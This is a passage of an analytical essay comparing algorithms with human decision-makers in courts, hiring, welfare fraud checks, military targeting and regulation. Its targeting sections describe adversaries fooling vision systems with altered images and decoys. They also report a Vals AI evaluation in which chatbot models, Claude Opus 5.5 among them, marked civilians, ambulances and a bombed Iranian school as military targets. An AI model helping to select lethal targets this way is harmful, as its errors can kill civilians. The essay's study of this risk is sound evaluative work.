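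A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted model removed this gap, and its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, was 12.1% lower. The paper calls this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, not from the fairness adjustment. That correction alone cut the error by about 12.5%, and removing the discrimination then raised it slightly. A court that now uses a conventional model could still make it both fairer and more accurate.

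The theorem still applies to the adjusted model. As Arnold and colleagues acknowledge, the model will generally remain biased by at least one other definition, and someone who cares most about calibration could reasonably object to it. American law may be a bigger obstacle. The method uses each defendant's race to adjust the record, which could count as unlawful unequal treatment, while a conventional model could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The method also counts rearrest as misconduct, so it can't remove bias that enters through the label.

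Judges' decisions can be adjusted too. In a simulation, Arnold and colleagues gave the most discriminatory judges quotas for the share of each race they released, which cut the average gap by 36%. Quotas for every judge almost eliminated it. These quotas would probably face the same legal objection, but a city that compares an adjusted algorithm with unadjusted judges is correcting only one side of the comparison.

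### When a biased tool advises a fair person

Researchers who study hiring can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by writing the applications themselves. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates whose CVs were of comparable quality but suggested different races through names and memberships. A fair recruiter should pick each group about equally often, so the researchers did not need to know how anyone would have performed in the job.

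Participants treated racial groups equally when they had no AI advice or when their simulated AI showed no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of choices, so the biased tool made their decisions less fair. The participants were volunteers in an online study and knew that researchers were studying their choices, which may have made them more careful than a recruiter with 200 applications to read. Experiments with real employers have often found racial discrimination, so the equal treatment here is weak evidence about recruiters in general. The study is better evidence that biased advice changes people's choices, since it compares people under the same artificial conditions. This effect also supports Narayanan's point that an employer who wants to know whether hiring is fair has to test the recruiter and the tool together.

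### Amsterdam's welfare model

Public agencies seldom compare an algorithm's fairness with that of their own staff before they adopt it, but Amsterdam did. Dutch authorities had particular reason to be careful, because an automated system they used in the 2010s had wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. As Narayanan notes, the scandal led the prime minister and his whole cabinet to resign. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated what Amsterdam did after the scandal and published their findings in 2025.

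Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, which caseworkers already did by judgment. The city hoped the model would find more of the faulty applications while investigating fewer people. Its developers trained it on the results of past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age. They also chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain.

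The first version did not use nationality, but in the city's tests it still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then changed how heavily different cases counted in training, and the gap on the test data shrank to a level the city accepted.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months, alongside its caseworkers. The pilot met two of the conditions for a fair comparison, because the model and the caseworkers handled the same stream of applicants and both were judged against investigators' findings. It could not fully meet the third, because nobody learned whether the applications that neither the model nor a caseworker flagged were faulty. The pilot could therefore provide more evidence about people wrongly flagged than about faulty applications missed.

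During the pilot the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. The correction had balanced the errors in a set of past investigations, but new applicants differed from the people caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Chance may also have played a part, because a three-month pilot yields few wrongly flagged people once researchers divide them by nationality and sex. A city that saw only the test data would have concluded that the correction had worked.

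The model was also no better than the caseworkers at its main task, finding applicants who needed investigating, and it flagged more people than they did. Amsterdam could perhaps have adjusted the weights again and run another pilot, but that would have subjected more residents to investigations to test a tool that had shown no advantage. The city ended the project and left the decision to its caseworkers.

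## Targeting in war, where an opponent adapts

Amsterdam could test its model on real applicants because a wrong flag led to an investigation, which the city could later drop. In war, a wrong flag can get someone killed, and the enemy often tries to cause such errors. Armies nevertheless use algorithms to find targets, and some writers think machines could eventually decide whom to attack better than soldiers do.

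In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to make mistakes, but fewer than soldiers make. He argues that a robot would have no need to protect itself, would not become angry or frightened, and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It would also be less prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new facts into a story they already believe. Arkin designed software called an "ethical governor", which would block any shot that broke the rules of war written into the system.

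To show how soldiers behave, he cites a survey that US Army medical staff ran in Iraq in 2006. About 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had needlessly hit a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. About 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants.

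The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall well short of the law, especially since people tend to under-report their own misconduct. But it counted respondents rather than decisions, and most of what they admitted was not killing, so it doesn't show the rate at which soldiers shoot the wrong person. That rate is the human baseline needed to test Arkin's claim.

Drawing on psychology, Heller argued in 2023 that people who reject autonomous weapons for not being human compare them with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps negative emotions in check and reliably acts on the conclusions. Decades of research suggest that no such soldier exists. Heller is right to insist on a comparison with real soldiers, but a list of human biases doesn't establish how often those soldiers make errors either.

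Past disasters can support either side of the argument over whether computers identify targets more accurately than people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both airmen. People also make mistakes when they are far from danger. In August 2021 American analysts followed a car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours before a strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias.

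The benefit of a machine's lack of emotion depends on how many wrongful killings emotion causes. Suppose that of every 100 wrongful killings by soldiers, 30 come from anger, panic or revenge and 70 from honest misidentification. A machine without emotions that identified people exactly as well as soldiers do would cause 70. If it misidentified people 50% more often, it would cause 105, more than the soldiers did. Arkin's governor could not prevent these errors, because it applies the rules to the sensor data it receives, even when the data are wrong. Emotions can also save lives, as when a soldier refuses an order to shoot prisoners. A machine would carry out that order unless somebody had programmed a rule against it and nobody had removed the rule.

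### When the enemy chooses the cases

A tested error rate is a weighted average. If condition *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the test cases, and the system is wrong in a share *eᵢ* of them, then

average error = *w₁e₁* + *w₂e₂* + *w₃e₃* + …

Suppose a system that identifies vehicles is wrong in 1% of clear scenes and 21% of scenes where something partly hides the vehicle. If 95% of the test scenes are clear, its average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. If the enemy starts partly hiding half its vehicles, the error rate rises to 11%, and if it partly hides all of them, to 21%. The system is the same, but its average error depends on the mix of scenes, which the designers chose for the test and the enemy can influence in war.

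A system with a low average error rate can also have a very high error rate in one condition. If a condition makes up a share *w* of the test, its error rate could be as high as the average divided by *w*, up to 100%. With an average of 2%, the system could therefore be wrong every time in any one condition that makes up 2% or less of the test. The average gives no information about conditions that the test left out.

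An enemy's adaptation to a targeting system is a form of distribution shift. Unlike patients assessed by a sepsis model, an enemy studies the system in order to defeat it, and gains more from doing so the better the system works. A good result last month can therefore be a reason to expect a worse one next month, so a test before purchase does not reliably predict how the system will perform over a long war.

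Deception can cause errors in either direction. Hiding military vehicles, or making them look harmless, leads to missed targets, while decoys draw fire that may kill people nearby. An opponent could also alter the images a system receives. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can change an image model's output. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) describes a study in which AI scholars warned that adversaries could easily manipulate commercial AI tools adapted for war, and that bad data would make civilians more likely to become targets. If fighters pass as civilians, an army may respond by lowering its threshold for attack, and some real civilians will then meet it.

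Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will fool them all until the developer fixes the weakness. Soldiers vary more, although training together gives them some of the same habits. But a software fix can reach every copy in a day, while retraining an army takes months.

People are deceived too, of course. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the invasion of France would come at Calais. The weakness of computer vision therefore does not show that soldiers would do better. To find out, an army could show people and a machine the same scenes for the same length of time, some of them altered by a team trying to fool the people and others by a team trying to fool the machine. Suppose it got these invented results:

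| Scenes | People wrong | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 5% | 2% |
| Deception designed to fool people | 20% | 8% |
| Deception designed to fool the machine | 6% | 45% |

A test would favour the machine if it contained no deception, or only the tricks that armies have always played on each other. But if the enemy designs its deception for whichever decider it faces, people are wrong 20% of the time and the machine 45%. People also do better if more than about 7% of scenes contain deception aimed at the machine and the rest contain none. The army could run the test without any shooting, but would need to repeat it over several rounds, because each side learns, and to include people who use the machine as an adviser.

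No army appears to have published such a test. The few public comparisons of people with machines are cruder, and people did better in them. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while the figure for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, was closer to 60%, and below 30% in snow. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can finish an attack by itself once a person has picked the target, and says that such weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans. Image models have improved quickly, so the 2024 figures may be out of date, but a claim that newer models are more accurate than people would need a new comparison.

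### Lavender's 90%

The best-known accuracy figure for a targeting system in use comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine *+972* in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system used surveillance data to rate how likely each person was to be a member, and at one point it had marked 37,000 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

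According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists. From then on, they said, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

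The 90% is a positive predictive value, the share of marked people who were affiliated with a militant group. It doesn't measure the share of militants that Lavender missed or the share of civilians it marked. If the figure held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. The officers said the people marked in error included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who happened to share a militant's name.

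The label is also a proxy for whether someone is a lawful target. The law of war allows attacks on fighters, and on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a wider category, because Hamas also governed Gaza. The check could therefore count someone as correctly identified even though the army had no right to kill them.

Intelligence staff judged which names were correct, so the check shows how often Lavender agreed with them but not whether it was more accurate than they were. Nobody outside the army is known to have repeated it. The reporting also did not include the share of correct names among people whom officers had picked without Lavender, which is the figure most needed to support a claim that Lavender did better.

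Even as a measure of agreement, the 90% applied to one list at one time. The officers said the army changed the rating a person needed to be listed, depending on how many targets it wanted. Suppose a list of 10,000 names is 90% correct, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of which 60% are correct. The longer list is 75% correct, and each added person has a 40% chance of being there by mistake. The data can change too, because people in a war lose their phones or hand them to relatives, and a system that tracks a phone may then follow the wrong person. The 90% also does not count bystanders, so a strike on a correctly identified fighter at home could kill his whole family and still count as a success.

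### Who counts as a civilian, and who counts the dead

Comparing civilian deaths with and without AI would avoid some of these problems, if someone could count the deaths reliably. TRT World's *When official narratives on drone strikes become the sole reported truth* cites a 2012 *New York Times* report that American officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless proven otherwise. Under that rule, even a system that picked groups of men at random would appear to kill hardly any civilians, because the decision to strike them also labels them as combatants. The Intercept (2019) described a man in Somalia whom the US military classed as a terrorist although he was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the armed group the strikes targeted.

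Counts of civilian deaths also depend on who makes them. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, has confirmed 6 civilian deaths there. Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm, has listed 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?") reports both figures, citing *The Guardian*. The higher count is about 28 times the lower one, a much larger difference than a targeting system would make by halving civilian deaths, so researchers must use the same source throughout a comparison.

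The gap arises partly from different standards of proof. AFRICOM confirmed carrying out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that AFRICOM found too little evidence to attribute the deaths of 10 to 12 civilians to them. AFRICOM applies a preponderance standard, under which American responsibility must be more likely than not, and it did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area, but there was also ground fighting, so its data do not show who killed each person. AFRICOM's standard may miss deaths that American forces caused, and Airwars' may include some that they did not.

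Official figures can also change suddenly. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). When so few strikes can kill so many people, averages are unstable. A new system could look excellent for two years and then look worse than what it replaced after a single day of very deadly strikes.

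Secrecy also makes it hard to compare algorithms with humans, since outsiders rarely know which strikes involved AI. A student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024, on a night of 85 American strikes. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that an official said algorithms had helped choose that night's targets, but that the military later could not say whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him. In Somalia, outsiders cannot even be sure which strikes were American. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) counts 329 likely American airstrikes, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245.

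### Somalia before and after Project Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined what happened to civilians after the US military began using Project Maven in Somalia. Airwars and The Intercept published the investigation on 18 November 2026. Maven uses computer vision to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and satellite images, and people then decide whether to attack. Maven reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book on the programme.

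The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article. Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

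Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths and deadlier strikes for the other 19. Maven is meant partly to find more targets and find them faster, so one would expect strikes to increase if it worked. To keep the total at 25 deaths despite the extra strikes, the military would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58%.

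But any of several other changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without Maven. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, the rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened them and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors.

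Later years suggest that policy matters a great deal. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 American strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second. Strikes fell by more than three-quarters under Biden even though the military was still developing Maven, so the software may allow more strikes but clearly does not make a government carry them out.

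The rise in deaths per strike is also less certain than it looks. If civilians came to harm in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones, which roughly fits the reported shares, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Recording may also have changed, because Airwars took over the Somalia count from another organisation in 2019 and found more deaths when it reviewed the older cases. Other countries may have caused some of the earlier deaths. A news report archived by News Sniffer describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017. Only 14 of the strikes had American support, and the UN blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties.

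In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion but do not show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, though the headline might suggest it did. The Intercept says that other factors contributed. Maven may even have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more, but showing that would require evidence from another source.

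The early technology makes a large benefit unlikely. Manson writes that Maven's first models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had gathered much of the footage they first trained the models on.

A closer comparison would leave out strikes made under the old rules by starting in March 2017, but it would have only nine months of data before Maven. The Pentagon could make a better comparison because it knows, or could have recorded, which strikes used Maven. In 2018 it could also have given the software to randomly chosen shifts of analysts. Such comparisons are harder now. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so there are almost no unaided strikes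 from that war to compare them with.

A test of detection doesn't measure whether people correctly judge what the software finds. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost an arm when the Americans hit the car he was in, and his two friends were killed. He says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never published the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly found a vehicle and a person wrongly decided that it was a threat, but a test of detection would count this as a success. Software that detects more things gives people more chances to make fatal mistakes as well as correct judgements.

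AI could instead help to stop attacks. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification, and describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. A system that can only pause attacks could save lives without being better than a soldier, provided that soldiers do not become less careful because they have it. An enemy could exploit the system by imitating the signs it looks for, so an army would also have to test whether it can be fooled this way.

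### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of major American combat operations against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Futurism reported an early count of more than 175. The school stood next to a military compound, and satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 show a wall had separated the two for years.

The cause is less certain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* relays a September Bloomberg report that "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI" contributed. According to that report, some American staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software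 was at fault. In November the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way.

If Bloomberg's account is correct, the blame is hard to divide between people and machines. A careful analyst might have made the same mistake with an old photograph, and a good image model might have avoided it with a new one. A claim about accuracy in war therefore has to cover the model, the pictures an army uses in practice, and the staff who actually check them.

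The staff matter because armies usually present such software as advice to people, who remain in charge. The engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks the software differs only superficially from an autonomous weapon, because people tend to defer to a computer's suggestions. She argues that a model too unreliable to fire a weapon is also too unreliable to recommend a target. Her argument is convincing if the reviewer has only 20 seconds to check a target, but it goes too far if the reviewer has the time and information to catch mistakes.

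The evaluation company Vals AI used Minab in a test of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. Its report, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), covers 14 models from eight developers. In one part of the test, the models marked targets in drone pictures of an invented battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine. Most of the pictures were computer-generated. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or unable to fight. In another part, the models looked for military targets in satellite images of Minab taken before the strike.

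*AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, states that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, more often than any other model, while OpenAI's models never marked it. But when Vals described the task differently, with pictures of the same place, three of OpenAI's models marked it in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials. Because the error rate depends so heavily on the wording of the request, it is not a stable property of the model.

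The study mainly tested whether models would help with targeting. Vals states that it did not evaluate their accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military work. It did not test any fielded weapon. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Vals considers general-purpose models too slow to choose targets live and too demanding for the computers that a drone can carry. The researchers also had no access to the versions that the Pentagon uses. Nothing in the study shows that Claude or any other model it tested had a part in the real strike.

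Thirty-two trials on one school show how consistently a model repeats a mistake, not how often it would make one across many schools. Vals chose this school because it had already been bombed, so it was probably a harder case than most. Neither Vals' summary nor Bloomberg's account gives a score for human analysts who saw the same images, so 22 out of 32 is alarming but doesn't show whether the model is worse than a person. Researchers could get that score cheaply by giving the same photographs, mixed with pictures of other schools and of real military buildings, to trained analysts who did not recognise the place.

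The results count against inferring skill at targeting from a model's general ability. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only scarce experts could do before. Both findings may well be true, because locating a person from fragments of information is a different task from recognising that a building is a school. In response to the Vals report, Anthropic said that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

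Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that American forces used language models in Iran to identify and prioritize targets. It also says that armed forces are adopting such models far faster than anyone can test them for real conditions.

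## What regulators require before a system may be used

Armed forces and other organizations use systems that nobody has compared with people. Most laws on automated decisions do not require such a comparison, even when the developer advertises one. Regulators usually check whether a product is safe enough or similar to one already on sale. A system can meet either standard and still make more errors than the people it replaces.

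The table compares eight sets of rules on five points.

| Rules | Comparison with people? | Threshold | Whose data | Before or after release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Only for some software that helps doctors read images | As safe and effective as an older device, or a "reasonable assurance" of both | The manufacturer's | Mostly before | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
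| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | "Appropriate" accuracy | The provider's | Before, then monitoring | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | A careful and competent human driver | The company's, then road data | Both | The government |
| UN rules on automated lane keeping | Yes, with a model of a driver | Avoid the crashes that the model driver would avoid | The manufacturer's and the testers' | Mostly before | A national approval authority |
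| US federal vehicle rules | No | None for the quality of automated driving | Companies' crash reports | After | The federal road safety agency |
| Risk scores in US courts | No | Usually none | Court and arrest records | Often after | Varies by state |
| Article 36 weapon reviews | No | Lawful use is possible | The state's own | Before | The same state |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Failures at "acceptable levels" | The military's and its contractors' | Before, then monitoring | Pentagon officials |

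### Medical devices in the United States

An AI device can reach American hospitals by three main routes. The great majority take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. This means the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker can apply through the De Novo route, and later products can then use it as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must give the FDA scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

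A substantial equivalence review compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, so it gives no information about how the new device compares with doctors unless somebody compared the predicate with them. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the first device finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept each successor if it finds at most two percentage points fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor could then find only 80%. The FDA has no such fixed margin and can ask for more evidence, but the example shows why a long chain of clearances is weak support for a superiority claim.

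Under the De Novo route, the FDA can require better evidence without requiring a comparison with humans. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The company tested it on about 900 patients in primary care clinics. The device had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others, and it achieved about 87% and 90%. The trial did not measure how well doctors would have done. It scored the device against diagnoses by specialists at a reading centre, so the device could not have outscored them. This was a sensible test for clinics with no eye specialist, because many of their patients would otherwise get no eye examination.

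American rules require the makers of some software that marks suspicious areas on medical images to test whether doctors detect or diagnose disease better with the software than without it. Typically, the same doctors read the same images both ways. This shows whether the software helps doctors, which is what a hospital that keeps its radiologists needs to know, but not whether the software could replace them.

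Few cleared devices have been tested in a trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on 903 AI devices. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study, which collects its cases after the study begins, and 12 had a randomised trial. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43%). It counted tests on old patient records as validation, which means many of the other 57% also had fairly weak evidence.

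Public summaries can leave out studies that the FDA's reviewers saw, so the true shares may be somewhat better. A randomised trial would also be excessive for software that only measures the size of an organ. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device beats its doctors can use only what the company or independent researchers publish.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, often within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, since validated and unvalidated devices may differ in other ways, and many recalls only fix a minor fault.

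Recent rule changes partly address software updates. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a company can submit a plan that describes future changes to its AI and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Patients can then benefit from improvements sooner, but the evidence for the updated version comes from the company's own test. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies report performance for different groups of patients and explain how they will monitor the device.

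In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on software that advises doctors. Under the new guidance, more programs that give a single recommendation can avoid review if the doctor can check the reasoning. Software that the FDA doesn't review may have no official test. Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

### The EU AI Act

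The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a single law that covers many kinds of decision. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include tools used to assist judges, select job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It also requires robustness against errors and attacks, including inputs designed to fool the system.

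The Act does not require providers to compare a system's performance with that of people. The provider chooses the threshold, and "appropriate" could mean better than the present staff or good enough to be useful. Suppose a city requires that at least 30% of the welfare applications its model flags be faulty, and the model reaches 33%. The model passes even if 40% of the applications that caseworkers pick by judgment are faulty. Amsterdam learned that its model was no better than its caseworkers by running a pilot that the Act would not have required.

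For most high-risk uses, including welfare, hiring and the courts, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, and some products that other EU safety laws already cover. The outside body can catch a badly run test, but it checks the system against the Act's requirements, so it does not have to check how well people do the same job.

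Technical standards could fill some of this gap by specifying how to measure accuracy. The standards were late, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a public agency in the EU can introduce a listed system without meeting Articles 9 and 15, though data protection and equality law still apply.

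### Driverless vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human baseline in law. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

These aims can conflict. The American death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles for all drivers and roughly 0.64 for sober ones. A driverless fleet with a rate of 0.9 would save lives if it replaced average drivers, which would meet the second aim. It would probably not meet the first, because a careful and competent driver is sober. Parliament therefore chose a stricter standard than Waymo did when it compared its cars with the average driver.

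Measurement is the harder problem because police do not record crash rates for careful and competent drivers as a group. Deaths are also too rare to allow a reliable comparison before release, so the government will have to rely on less serious crashes, simulation and a review of how the company manages safety. The Act also requires the government to monitor the vehicles after release and publish reports on how they perform against the principles.

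UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, sets a more exact standard for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It includes a mathematical model of how a careful driver responds to hazards such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 19 metres. The model driver then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The automated system must avoid any crash that the model driver would avoid.

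Testers can run this comparison in an afternoon instead of waiting for cars to drive hundreds of millions of miles. But it covers only the situations tested, and it mostly rewards quick reactions, which computers are good at. A car could pass and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard is again a competent and careful human driver.

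The United States has no such federal requirement. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but do not set a minimum level of driving performance for automated systems. The federal road safety agency has required reports of certain crashes since 2021 and relaxed the reporting rules in 2025. It can also investigate defects and order recalls. No federal rule required Waymo to publish its comparison with human drivers.

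Some states do more. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, and can withdraw them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended the company's permits, partly on the grounds that it had withheld information about the crash. Checks after release can work quickly, but they depend on honest reports and on someone having the power to stop the service.

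### Risk scores in American courts

No American agency has to approve a risk score before a court uses it. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its formula secret and he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

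The court allowed the use of COMPAS but said that the score must not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that users must keep checking the tool as populations change. The court did not set a minimum accuracy or ask whether the tool predicted better than judges. A warning is a weak safeguard if judges cannot tell how much to discount the score.

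Some laws go further and require validation. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Attorney General to review and validate the federal prison system's risk tool every year and to publish the results. California requires agencies that use risk tools before trial to validate them at least every three years. Validation usually means checking whether people with higher scores are rearrested more often, and whether this holds across groups. A tool can pass this check and still make worse decisions than the local judges, as Dane County's did on new violent crime. The check also has the same faults as the arrest labels it relies on.

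### Weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target, but they do not have to ask whether it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers with ordinary weapons. The state reviews its own weapon and usually keeps the result secret. The United States has not joined the Protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

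The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests of whether an autonomous weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take feasible countermeasures. Significant changes to the software or the setting can require new tests, and somebody must monitor the weapon once it is in use. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

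The directive does not require anyone to compare a weapon with soldiers. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no number. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 2% of engagements, a limit of 3% could let officials approve a weapon that did worse than the soldiers, while a limit of 0.5% could lead them to reject a better one that erred in 1%.

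A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), states that automated functions can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The government uses this claim to answer calls for a ban, but its own approval process does not test it.

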